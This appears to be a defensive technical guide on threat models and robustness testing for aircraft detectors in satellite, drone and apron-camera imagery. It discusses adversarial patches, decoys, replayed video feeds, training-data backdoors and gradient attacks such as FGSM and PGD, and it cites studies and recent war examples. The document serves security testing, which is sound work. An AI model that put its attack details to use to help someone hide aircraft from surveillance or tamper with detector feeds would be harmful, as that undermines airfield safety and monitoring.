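The rules that apply to a ground-based detector can still fail to cover a physical attack on it. The safety assessment usually starts from faults and human error, and a patterned sheet laid on an apron is neither. The security assessment usually starts from access to networks and data, which the person laying the sheet doesn't need. An operator can close this gap without waiting for EASA by naming the hazard in both assessments ("a pattern in the scene causes the detector to miss an aircraft in every frame") and making one person responsible for testing for it.

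## Working out what an attacker of overhead imagery can do

A hazard worded as "a pattern in the scene causes the detector to miss an aircraft in every frame" leaves too many patterns to test. A threat model narrows them down by stating in writing what the attacker wants, knows and can access. A test result means little without one, because a detector that resists a printed sheet on the apron may fail immediately against someone who can edit its video.

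### Goal, knowledge and point of access

An attacker can try to hide an aircraft, make the detector report one that isn't there, or change the type it reports. The threat model should also state where the attack has to work, for how long and on how many aircraft. A ten-minute attack that hides whatever is parked on stand 14 is far easier than one that hides any aircraft anywhere.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, set out the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and strategy for an attack on a car detector. Their attacker wants to hide cars in one chosen place, under varying conditions, and can photograph that place beforehand. The team computed its patches from 780 images of a side street, taken from a building at a height of 40 metres, and 500 images of a car park, taken by a drone at 60 metres. An attacker can know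 the scene without knowing the detector, and knowledge of the scene is usually easier to get.

Du and colleagues assume a white-box attacker. This is realistic if the detector comes from open-source code, or if the attacker can get a copy and reverse-engineer it. An attacker without a copy may still be able to query the detector. *ColorFD* (2026) describes a black-box method that computes physical patches against remote-sensing detectors using only the detection results they return. If a company lets customers upload images and returns bounding boxes, an attacker can test patterns by paying for a subscription.

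The threat model should also state what the attacker knows about the defences. *ARMOR* (2026) considers a fixed camera above a street and a driver who wants one car to go undetected. It tests its defences against two attackers. The first knows nothing about the defences and relies on transfer, which the paper calls the most practical attack. The second optimises a patch directly against the defence. A defence that stops only the uninformed attacker may still be worth having, but its developer shouldn't describe it as robust.

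The last entry is the point of access.

| Point of access | What an attacker could do there | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Lay a sheet, paint the apron, park a decoy | Entry to the airfield, or control of the aircraft |
| Sensor | Shine a light into the lens, stick a film over it | A ladder for a mast; a powerful laser for a satellite |
| Transmission | Alter or replace images on their way to the detector | A break-in at the operator or its image supplier |
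| Archive | Alter stored images that people or software use later | An account that can change files |
| Training data | Add wrong labels or images with a hidden trigger | A way into a dataset that the developer uses |

Results from one row don't carry over to another. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that attacks on pixels show what is possible when the imaging process doesn't interfere, as it always does with a printed decal.

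An attacker with access to the pixels may also have no need for an adversarial input. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, note in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an intruder in the defender's network could probably do worse than perturb some images. They find the attack more plausible when one company collects the images and another analyses them, as is often the case in satellite monitoring, because an attacker could then alter the images in transit.

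Processing images on board the satellite would change what an attacker could tamper with in transit. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* proposes a small satellite that would run the detector itself and transmit only coordinates, confidence scores and times. Nobody could alter the image on its way to the ground, because it would never be sent. But an intruder in the link could forge detections, and an analyst would have no image to check them against.

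### What overhead imagery gives and denies an attacker

A satellite at a modest off-nadir angle always captures the tops of objects, at a scale the attacker can look up. A patch therefore doesn't have to work from many distances and angles, as one on a road sign does, but this advantage holds only within a narrow range of angles. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a 2-metre decal on two pickups and a box truck, photographed from heights of 19 to 63 metres. They had computed the decal for near-nadir views against SegFormer-B0, a network that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The attack succeeded in 29% of cases within 10 degrees of the nadir, 17% between 20 and 30 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees. A tower camera, which views the airfield at a slant, is therefore hard to fool with patterns designed for overhead views.

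A fixed camera also gives the attacker a background that hardly changes. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, a single printable decal that had to work on every vehicle fooled the network in 10 of 24 simulated near-nadir frames. When they computed a separate printable decal for each frame, all 24 attacks succeeded. They treat this as an upper bound, because the attacker would need to know the exact frame in advance and the per-frame decals did not have to withstand changes from printing. An attacker could predict the frame more closely for a fixed camera that always shows the same marked stands than for a moving drone.

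Satellite passes are predictable, so an attacker can lay out a pattern for a pass and remove it afterwards. Earlier images of the site also help the attacker compute the pattern. Czaja and colleagues digitally placed 50-metre square patches in sequences of at least eight satellite images of the same site. Patches computed from one image per site produced the label the attacker wanted 19% of the time, and patches computed from four images did so 53% of the time. These rates may overstate how well the patches work on new images, because the researchers describe measuring success across the whole sequence, which suggests that the images used to compute each patch also counted towards the score. In a sequence of eight, one image is 12.5% and four are 50%, so much of the improvement may come from those images. One patch made the classifier label a helipad as an office building in one image but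 failed in the next, which was nearly identical.

Aircraft and airfields offer large flat surfaces. The patch that Du and colleagues put on a car roof measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres, about one square metre, while a Boeing 737 has roughly 125 square metres of wing. But few people could cover a wing unnoticed unless they control the aircraft. The ground beside it is easier to reach, and detectors seem to rely on it. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, mapped which parts of an image influenced an aircraft detector and concluded that the area immediately around the aircraft plays a key role. They therefore put their pattern on the ground around the aircraft and tested it with scale models. This also avoids a dilemma they describe, that a patch on the aircraft either barely registers in the image because it is small or hides much of the aircraft because it is large.

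Rotation mostly helps the defender, because aircraft can face any direction in an overhead image and a reusable pattern has to work at every angle. But painted lines fix the heading of an aircraft on a stand, so an attacker targeting only one stand can compute the pattern for that heading.

A large number of aircraft can make it harder for an attacker to hide all of them but easier to hide one. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, describe the objects in overhead images as "globally sparse and locally dense". Airports fit this description, with dozens of aircraft packed around the terminals and kilometres of grass and concrete elsewhere. Hiding all 40 aircraft on an apron probably takes close to 40 patterns. An attacker who wants to hide only one needs a single pattern, and an analyst is less likely to notice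 a count falling from 40 to 39 than from one to zero. The empty ground also leaves plenty of room for false aircraft.

Haze, rain, snow and changing vegetation make physical patterns less reliable. In Du and colleagues' car-park images, their best roof patch cut a car's objectness score by an average of 88%, but by only 77% when they added simulated weather. Including weather while computing the patch did not help. An attacker who alters pixels, however, can disguise the changes as haze. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) develops fog-like changes that mislead scene classifiers. The fog is meant to look natural because it is so common in satellite images.

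Image suppliers also protect the detector without meaning to. They resample images to a regular grid and often compress them, and either step can disturb a finely tuned pattern. In one example, the RAND researchers digitally pasted a patch into a satellite image and tested it on a Faster R-CNN detector trained on xView. Resizing either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect entirely. An attacker can try to allow for resizing by randomly resizing the patch while computing it, but that brought no noticeable improvement in the one case the researchers tried. An intruder who alters the images after the supplier has processed them avoids this problem.

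### How much of a pattern reaches the detector

The strongest limit on a physical attack against satellite imagery is the small number of pixels the pattern occupies. At a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres, a 36-metre wingspan is 120 pixels across, while a 2-metre decal is only 2 / 0.3 = 6.7 pixels across. A detailed decal designed on a computer will therefore lose nearly all of its detail in the image.

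Shrestha and colleagues express the loss as a ratio. A digital pattern consists of small coloured squares called texels. If a patch has R texels along one side and is s metres wide, and the image has a GSD of g metres, then the number of texels per image pixel, along one side, is

ρ = R × g / s

From 40 metres up, their simulated camera has a GSD of roughly 0.056 metres. For a design 256 texels across and 2 metres wide, that makes ρ 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7.2. At a satellite's GSD of 0.3 metres, ρ is 38.4, so each pixel covers about 38.4 × 38.4, or 1,475, texels, and the whole design of 65,536 texels fills only about 44 pixels.

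Fine texture disappears because a pixel records a single brightness value for all the light from its patch of ground. Suppose the decal is a chessboard of black and white squares, each 8 millimetres wide. Every pixel receives light from about 740 black squares and 740 white ones and records the same mid-grey. A plain grey decal would produce the same image, so the detector can't distinguish the two. Enlarging the image can't recover the pattern, because the sensor never recorded it.

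Stripes need to be at least one pixel wide to have any chance of appearing in the image. Even 0.3-metre stripes, which are one pixel wide, average to grey if each pixel covers half of one stripe and half of the next. Blur from the lens and the atmosphere raises the minimum width further. Colour detail is lost more easily, because WorldView-3 records its colour bands at 1.24 metres or coarser, so a 2-metre decal is less than two colour pixels wide. Pan-sharpening adds finer brightness detail but cannot recover colours that the sensor has mixed.

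Attackers can make the pattern bigger, but its size quickly becomes a problem. At a GSD of 0.3 metres, a pattern must be 6 metres square to cover 20 by 20 pixels, wider than a 737's fuselage. The ground strips that Du and colleagues placed around cars were 3.2 metres long but only 0.2 metres wide, narrower than one pixel at that GSD.

The same arithmetic is a quick check on published digital attacks. Multiplying a patch's width in pixels by the GSD gives its width on the ground. The RAND researchers did this for a 160-pixel patch they computed on xView images and got a width of 48 metres, which gives an area of 2,304 square metres. They printed the patch on a sheet about 1.2 metres wide, roughly 40 times too small in each direction. They suspect that problems of scale are the main reason their printed patches failed in a desert trial.

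In simulation, a decal's success can fall quickly with height. With the camera looking almost straight down, the decal from Shrestha and colleagues fooled SegFormer-B0 in 47 of 68 cases from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 2 of 55 from 50 to 63 metres. Even at 63 metres, the GSD is below 0.1 metres, three times finer than in a good commercial satellite image. The test used only three vehicles, and a larger decal computed for greater heights might do better. Even so, while it is plausible that a 2-metre decal could hide something from a low drone, a claim that it does so from a satellite needs very strong evidence.

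### Would a tarpaulin, a decoy or a false image work better?

The RAND researchers proposed a test that would rule out many published attacks. They consider an attack contrived if the attacker could get the same result by an easier or more effective method. For example, an optimised sticker might defeat a stop-sign detector, but so would covering the sign with a plastic sheet. They argue that an adversarial patch for overhead imagery should at least match ordinary camouflage and decoys. They did not run this comparison, citing the project's limited scope, and thought the omission mattered less because their printed patches had worked so poorly.

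An attacker who wants to hide an aircraft could cover it with a tarpaulin. This requires no knowledge of the detector, but the tarpaulin takes time to fit and the aircraft can't move under it. An adversarial pattern could be smaller and leave the aircraft ready to fly, but anyone who looked at the image would still see the aircraft. The pattern is therefore worth using only if nobody looks at the image, or if analysts examine only what the detector has marked. The threat thus depends on how a service uses its analysts as well as on which network it chooses.

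A decoy is usually the best way to make a detector report an aircraft that isn't there. An inflatable or painted aircraft can fool both the detector and the analyst, whereas a patch of coloured noise that the detector labels "plane" fools only the detector. An intruder who controls the video feed can do something even simpler and hide a real aircraft by replaying an earlier recording of the empty stand.

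Recent wars provide examples of all these methods, but their effect on software is much harder to document than their use. In 2023, pictures appeared of Russian bombers with tyres laid across their wings. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called this a classic unclassified example of concealment. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, quotes Moore as saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. Moore was in a position to know, but named no models and gave no miss rates. The pictures also do not prove why the crews did it, since the tyres might also have been meant to shield the wings from small drones.

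Tyres are also crude compared with a computed pattern. A car tyre is about 0.65 metres across, or two pixels at a GSD of 0.3 metres, so the wing would look mottled in a satellite image. If that is enough to hide a bomber, it supports RAND's point, because an unoptimised covering, in effect a control patch, would already work. A tester can check this with little effort by pasting tyre-sized dark discs onto the wings in test images and measuring recall.

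In mid-2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks in occupied parts of Ukraine painted with black and white stripes. Ukrainian drones were attacking supply routes at the time. Two academics told RFE/RL that the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy said it would affect a detector whose training data had no such patterns. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, but expected the advantage to last only until developers retrained the system on striped trucks, after which the Russians could change the paint again.

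Others were doubtful. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted in Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), expected little more than a small psychological effect on the drone's operator, who might not notice the stripes through a thermal camera. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports Ukrainian analysts' objection that navies used such "dazzle" paint in the First World War to mislead optical rangefinders, and that machine vision works quite differently. A pattern designed for one purpose can still cause errors in a network that was not trained on it, but nobody on either side gave detection rates with and without stripes. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said only that Ukraine was adapting to new Russian camouflage and that a human always authorises a strike. The drones also fly far lower than satellites,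 so their cameras can resolve stripes that a satellite might blur.

Evidence on decoys has a similar gap. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that forces should aim deception at automated classifiers as well as commanders. Maurin, who served in Ukraine and founded a company that makes decoys, states that the effect on classifiers is a proposal and has not been observed. The article offers two useful criteria for judging any deception: whether the opponent spends more than the deceiver, and whether the deceiver gains freedom to act. It also warns that a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them.

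Fabricated satellite images are better documented. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), an AFP report, describes an image that the Tehran Times posted as proof that American radar equipment at a base in Qatar had been destroyed. Researchers found that it was a Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, taken the previous year and altered with AI. Cars were in identical positions in the original and the fake, but the fake still drew millions of views. Another fake was presented as showing an attack on the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran. It contained meaningless coordinates and an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI.

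The makers of these pictures aimed them at people, and the report mentions no detector that processed one. A detector given such a fake would correctly list the aircraft drawn in it, so better robustness to patches would not help. The defence is to establish where an image came from, or to obtain another image of the same place. When pictures appeared online of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger, the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to confirm that they were fake. A monitoring service that accepts images only from a contracted supplier, over an authenticated connection, is much less exposed to this kind of deception than one that collects them from social media.

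### Tampering with training data

Data poisoning means altering the training data to give the detector a flaw the attacker chose. In one form, called a backdoor or trojan, the attacker adds training images of unlabelled aircraft that carry a particular mark. The detector then learns to ignore aircraft with that mark. It performs normally in ordinary tests because the test images don't contain the mark. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites several studies of backdoors in networks that analyse satellite images, including Brewer et al. (2022) and Dräger et al. (2023).

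Aircraft detection is probably more exposed to tampering than most tasks because labelled images are scarce, so developers use whatever they can find or generate. The nanosatellite project described earlier needed more pictures of helicopters, so its developers produced them with an image generator and used an intermediate detector to label them automatically. This raised the helicopter F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 0.683 to 0.811. But anyone who had tampered with the generator or the intermediate detector could have passed errors on to the final system, though there is no sign that anyone did. Two easy precautions are to record the origin and checksum of every dataset and pretrained network, and to have a person check a sample of the automatic labels.

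A backdoor mark placed in the real scene is subject to the same resolution limit as a patch. It would have to be metres across to show up in satellite imagery, which makes it harder to hide. Unlike a patch, though, it can be a simple shape that survives blurring.

### A threat model for an apron camera service

In an invented but realistic example, a service tells apron staff whether a stand is free, using a camera on a 25-metre mast 150 metres from the stand. The camera has 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view, so near the middle of the picture one pixel covers about 0.045 metres across the line of sight. The camera looks down at a shallow angle, which stretches each pixel's footprint on the ground to about 0.27 metres along the line of sight. A 2-metre sheet lying on the apron would therefore be 44 pixels wide but only 7 deep. The same sheet fixed upright to the side of a van would be about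 44 pixels in both directions.

| Entry | Filled in for this service |
|---|---|
| Harmful error | The service reports an occupied stand as free, and staff send a vehicle or aircraft to it |
| Main goal | Hide the aircraft on one chosen stand for two minutes |
| Other goals | Invent aircraft on free stands to cause delays; relabelling is out of scope because the stand plan already gives the type |
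| Attackers considered | A person with an apron pass; an intruder in the camera network |
| Knowledge of the detector | White-box in the main tests, because the detector comes from open-source code; transfer from a different detector as the more likely case |
| Knowledge of the scene | Good: fixed camera, marked stands, public timetable, photographs from the terminal |
| Scene | Upright panels up to 2 m wide on vans and containers; ground sheets up to 6 m wide, for one night |
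| Sensor | Film or dirt on the lens, a bright lamp |
| Transmission | Altered frames, or a replay of an earlier recording of the empty stand |
| Archive and training data | One shared risk, because the supplier retrains the detector each year on stored video |
| Simpler alternatives to compare | A plain tarpaulin, a van parked in front of the camera, a covered lens |
| Out of scope | Repainting an airliner; attacks on other surveillance systems |
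| What to measure | Longest unbroken run of misses, and false aircraft per day, each with a control patch for comparison |

The replay should be tested first. It requires no knowledge of the detector, and even a perfect detector would report the stand as free, so the test should check whether the system can detect that the video is old. The panel on a van should be tested next, because vans and containers stand near aircraft all day and a printed panel on one would attract little attention. The large ground sheet can be tested later. From this mast it would span about 133 by 22 pixels, enough to carry a pattern, but apron staff routinely clear loose objects that an engine could suck in and would probably remove the sheet before the first departure.

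## Testing the detector with altered pixels

Testers usually start by altering pixels because the test needs only stored images, the detector's parameters and a graphics processor, and anyone with the same files can repeat it. Attacking a scene of 1,200 tiles with 40 steps per tile takes 48,000 passes through the detector, or 40 minutes at 50 milliseconds per pass.

This test shows how sensitive the detector is to pixel changes under conditions that favour the attacker. Chen and Chu note that digital attacks leave out the weather that aerial detectors face. Mei and colleagues add that cameras would not pick up a faint, image-wide change made to the scene itself, so a poor result represents a realistic attack only if someone can alter the image between capture and analysis. Even if nobody can, the result shows how small an alteration can change the detector's output.

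### Ordinary noise, blur and haze first

Before attacking the detector, the tester should measure how well it performs on images with ordinary defects. Otherwise, a drop in recall under attack could just mean that the detector fails on any disturbed image.

He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, built a baseline of this kind from the DOTA-v1.0 test images. They applied 19 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, and ran 11 detectors that had trained only on clean images. Their two summary measures are

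mPC = the mean AP50 over all 19 × 5 = 95 combinations

rPC = mPC / AP50 on clean images

RoI Transformer, a two-stage detector, had an AP50 of 76.1 on clean images and an mPC of 39.9, giving an rPC of 52%. Noise lowered AP50 the most. AP50 was 19.8 with Gaussian noise, compared with 51.5 with JPEG compression. These scores are averages over 15 classes, and the detector may do better than average on aircraft. In the cloudy images that He and colleagues examined, detection accuracy fell less for planes than for small vehicles.

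A detector can score well on clean images and poorly on noisy ones. When He and colleagues replaced RoI Transformer's backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) with the newer ConvNeXt-T, its AP50 fell by about one point on clean images but rose from 19.8 to 33.3 under Gaussian noise.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, found much smaller losses. They applied 12 corruptions to DIOR images and tested a detector with eight foundation models as backbones. Foundation models are networks trained on large general collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. The average loss was between 5.5 and 8.5 mAP points. With one backbone, SatMAE, Gaussian noise lowered mAP by only 3.9 points, compared with 56 for RoI Transformer in the earlier study. The gap probably comes mostly from how strong each team made its noise. Test reports should therefore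 give noise in grey levels (the 256 steps of brightness in an 8-bit image), because "severity 3" can mean very different amounts of noise.

A change of scale was the most harmful corruption for seven of the eight backbones. A service that buys images from several satellites with different ground sample distances should include scale changes in its baseline, along with its supplier's actual compression settings. The tester should apply corruptions to the whole scene before cutting it into tiles, as He and colleagues did, because real haze and compression occur before tiling.

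### One step or many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here x is the image, y is the correct answer, L is the loss (a measure of the network's error) and ∇L is its gradient. Every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the error, and "clip" keeps each value within the valid brightness range.

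The iterated version takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

In this version, "clip" also keeps every value within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual standard, starts from a random point within the allowed range. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a set of tools that includes these attacks for object detectors, explains that runs that always start at the clean image may need many steps and may still stay close to it.

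An example with two pixels shows why repetition helps. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, each limited to 4 grey levels up or down, and suppose the loss rises by 3a + b − 0.6ab. At the clean image, raising either pixel increases the loss, so FGSM raises both by 4, which increases the loss by 12 + 4 − 9.6 = 6.4.

The iterated attack moves in steps of one level and also begins by raising both a and b. After two steps, the gradient for b is negative (1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2), so the attack starts lowering b while still raising a. After four steps, a is 4, b is 0 and the loss has risen by 12. After eight steps, b is −4 and the loss has risen by 17.6, the maximum within these limits.

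The number of steps matters as well as their size. Mei and colleagues mention a rule that sets the step size α to ε/T for T steps, which automatically keeps every pixel within its limit. In the example, this rule with T = 4 would stop the attack at 12, because no steps would remain to move b to the other end of its range.

### From one label to a list of boxes

A classifier gives one label per image, but a detector predicts many candidate boxes, and its loss combines errors in their position, class and often objectness. This is one reason why *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) describes detectors as harder to attack than classifiers. Raising the total loss degrades the output unpredictably. It may hide one aircraft but only shift the box around another.

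Testers should choose a loss that matches the hazard they are testing for. To hide aircraft, the attack should lower objectness, or the highest class score if the detector has no objectness score. Lowering only the "plane" score may make the detector label a plane as a helicopter, which would still trigger a runway warning. To create false aircraft, the attack should raise the scores of candidate boxes over empty ground.

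Attacks on box position can look more harmful than they are. If an attack shifts a 100-by-100-pixel box sideways by 34 pixels, its IoU with the true box is 6,600 / 13,400, or 0.49. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detection is scored as a miss and a false alarm. But at a GSD of 0.3 metres, the box has moved only about 10 metres, and an analyst counting aircraft would still get the right number.

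An attack that targets only one box can fail to hide an aircraft, because the detector may produce several boxes for it. Suppose a detector produces three boxes for one aircraft, with confidences of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.86. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the first and deletes the others. If the attack lowers only the first box's confidence to 0.20, NMS keeps the 0.90 box and the aircraft is still detected. The attack's loss therefore has to include every candidate box that overlaps the aircraft. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) credits Xie and colleagues with an early method, Dense Adversary Generation, that attacks many candidates at once.

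Detectors without NMS may lack this protection. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches against pedestrian detectors, argues that detectors without NMS have no redundant candidates to compensate for a suppressed one. Its results don't clearly support this, because under its patch YOLOv10n, which has no NMS, kept slightly more of its recall (67%) than YOLOv8n (64%).

An attack can also stop NMS from removing duplicate boxes. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) altered pixels so that the candidate boxes shrank. Two 100-pixel boxes whose centres are 20 pixels apart overlap heavily, so NMS deletes one. If both shrink to 15 pixels, they no longer overlap and NMS keeps both. The attack raised the false positive rate to 99.9% and reduced mAP to 0. The experiment did not use aerial images, but the test is worth running on any detector that relies on NMS.

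"Attack success rate" has no single meaning for a detector. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) defines it as the share of adversarial inputs that produce a wrong prediction, but in an image of 40 aircraft, a detector can be wrong about one or all of them. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports mAP, the share of real objects missed, and the number of false alarms per image. The last two are much easier to relate to a hazard when they are measured at the confidence threshold the service will use.

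### One perturbation for many images or many networks

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation usually means a single pattern of pixel changes that works on nearly any image. It suits an intruder on a live camera link, who can compute it beforehand and add it to each frame. It could also hide the same aircraft frame after frame, and so defeat a rule that waits for three misses in a row.

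Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, used "universal" differently, to mean altered images that fool many networks the attacker has never seen. Their Mixup-Attack blends ten images from different categories, then alters the target image until the early layers of a substitute network respond to it much as they do to the blend. Early layers detect simple features and tend to be similar across networks, so the changes also work well against other networks.

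The tests used scene classifiers and AID, a set of 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 categories, including airports. When ResNet18 was the substitute model used to craft the attacks, FGSM fooled ResNet18 on 82% of images but an unrelated network, RegNetX-16GF, on only 23%. The iterated attack fooled the two networks on almost 100% and 60% of images respectively, and Mixup-Attack on 95% and 87%. The iterated methods may have had an unfair advantage. They took five steps of one grey level each, and the clipping in the published formulas keeps pixel values valid but does not limit the total change, so they could have changed some pixels five times as much as FGSM did.

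These results are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies added control over which wrong label the network gives, according to *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*. Xu and Ghamisi published their altered images as a benchmark, UAE-RS, but it covers scene classification and pixel labelling, not detection. A fixed set of altered images is also a weak test, because a newer network can resist all of them and still fail against an attack computed for it.

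### The 2023 benchmark

Mei and colleagues ran the first broad robustness benchmark for remote sensing in 2023. It covered 23 scene classifiers and 20 detectors, including Faster R-CNN, several sizes of YOLOv5 and one based on Swin Transformer. The team ran the pixel attacks only on the classifiers and tested the detectors with natural noise and adversarial patches.

The team tested natural noise by adding seven kinds of noise and weather to DOTA images at five intensities. Random noise and salt-and-pepper noise (stray black and white pixels) reduced the detectors' performance most, while rain, snow and fog had less effect. YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 were the most robust. Neither one-stage nor two-stage designs had a clear advantage, which agrees with the rPC values He and colleagues measured.

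The 23 classifiers were tested against five pixel attacks on AID images. Most stayed above 50% accuracy under white-box FGSM with a small perturbation, but all fell below 0.05% under AutoAttack, which runs several strong attacks in turn and keeps any that succeeds. Some of this difference may come from perturbation size, but a tester who ran only the small FGSM attack would have dangerously overestimated the classifiers' robustness.

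The ranking of the classifiers also depended on the attack. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, ranked first against small FGSM changes, but ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, did against ten-step PGD. Changes computed on ResNet-50 transferred well to other ResNets, but changes computed on convolutional networks transferred poorly to transformers. Testing a detector with changes computed on a different kind of network can therefore overstate its robustness.

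### What 2025 and 2026 add

There are few recent results on pixel attacks against aircraft detectors in aerial images, so the best evidence comes from related tasks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested attacks on networks that compare two images of the same place and label what has changed. Gaussian noise and jitter had little effect, but gradient attacks lowered the networks' scores substantially. White-box attacks were generally much stronger than attacks transferred from a different architecture.

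General-purpose detectors show a similar pattern. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), pixel attacks could reduce mAP to below 5, and changes computed for models with a ResNet-50 backbone transferred to models with a ResNet-101 backbone, and vice versa. A black-box test should therefore include a substitute with the same type of backbone as the installed detector, because an attacker could guess the backbone type. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) notes that many transfer attacks overfit to their substitute and are less effective on other networks. A failed transfer is thus only weak evidence of robustness.

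Testing a transformer detector requires attacks designed for transformers. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that most published attacks target convolutional detectors and transfer poorly to the DETR family. The paper's attack disrupts attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of an image a transformer combines, and it transfers between two members of that family. An operator who replaces an old YOLO detector with a transformer and reruns the old attack files will probably see a large improvement, but much of it may disappear under an attack designed for the new detector.

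Foundation models have had even less testing. Li and colleagues used only natural corruptions. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) compares five detectors that search for whatever object the user names in text, but it uses unaltered aerial images. Nobody seems to have published a pixel-attack test of such detectors on aerial imagery. *GeoThreat* (2026) attacks large vision-language models that interpret remote-sensing images, which is a different task from detection.

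Public foundation models may make white-box attacks easier. According to *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025), if a company builds its detector on a public backbone, an attacker can download much of the architecture and weights that FGSM and PGD require. The tester should therefore also attack the backbone alone and check whether the resulting pixel changes fool the finished detector.

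In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) trained 20 networks to distinguish authentic satellite images from three kinds of manipulated ones: AI-generated changes, patches and small pixel changes. The networks most often confused authentic images with those that had small pixel changes. They also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of manipulation and on images from other sources. The study did not measure how well detectors find aircraft, but it suggests that screening software is least reliable against the small pixel changes discussed in this section. Protecting images on their way to the detector is probably a better use of resources than screening them.

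### Choosing the perturbation size and the number of steps

An intruder who can change pixels is not physically limited to changes of 2 grey levels. Small changes matter only because a person or a screening program might notice larger ones. No single value of ε is therefore correct, and the most useful result is a curve of recall against ε, from one grey level up to changes an analyst would plainly see. The invented recall figures below show what a sound test might look like.

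| Change per pixel (grey levels) | Random noise | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 51% |
| 2 | 89% | 63% | 18% |
| 4 | 88% | 57% | 3% |
| 8 | 85% | 59% | 0% |

The random-noise column serves the same purpose as a control patch. The noise changes each pixel by the same amount as the attacks but in a random direction, so the difference in recall between random noise and PGD shows the effect of choosing the direction deliberately. FGSM recall rises slightly at 8 levels because a single large step can overshoot. PGD recall should not rise this way, since a larger limit still allows every smaller change.

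An undefended detector's recall will probably be near zero in the last column, but the curve is still useful for comparing versions. If recall halves at 4 levels before a software update and at 1 level after it, the new version is more fragile, even if its score on unaltered images has improved.

A quarter of ε is a reasonable starting step size. The tester can then double the number of steps, starting from 10, until recall stops falling. Repeating the attack from several random starts helps, and an aircraft should count as found only if the detector finds it in every run. The tester should save the altered image in the format the service uses and reload it before scoring, because a change of 0.4 grey levels disappears when the software rounds to whole numbers.

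### How to notice that the attack was too weak

A high score under attack can mean that the detector is robust or that the attack did not work. The second explanation is common, particularly when the detector has a filter in front of it or has had adversarial training. Four results should make a tester suspicious:

- Recall stays well above zero even when ε is 128 grey levels. At that size, an attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey and erase the aircraft completely, so a working attack has to succeed.
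- PGD does worse than FGSM, or does worse with more steps.
- Random noise does about as much damage as the gradient attack.
- A transferred or universal perturbation beats a white-box attack of the same size. Chen and Chu cite an example from aerial image segmentation, in which a network called TCHNet labelled 17.82% of pixels correctly under PGD but only 15.16% under a universal perturbation. PGD could have found that same perturbation if it had the same limit, so either the limits differed or PGD had stopped too early.

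When an attack fails, the cause is often that the gradient never reaches the pixels. Rounding and some compression steps have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so computing the gradient through them gives no information about how to change the image. A common remedy is to run these steps normally but compute the gradient as if they had left the image unchanged.

Very confident scores cause a similar problem. At a confidence of 0.9999, the slope of the logistic function is 0.9999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001, which shrinks the gradient so much that low-precision arithmetic may round it to zero. Attacking the raw score, before the logistic function is applied, avoids this.

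A third mistake is to compute the loss from the detector's final list of aircraft. A box that NMS or the confidence threshold has removed contributes nothing to that loss, so the attack no longer lowers its score. A later step aimed at another aircraft can then push that score back over the threshold, and the tester will record a detection that a better attack would have prevented.

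## Testing the detector with simulated patches on and beside aircraft

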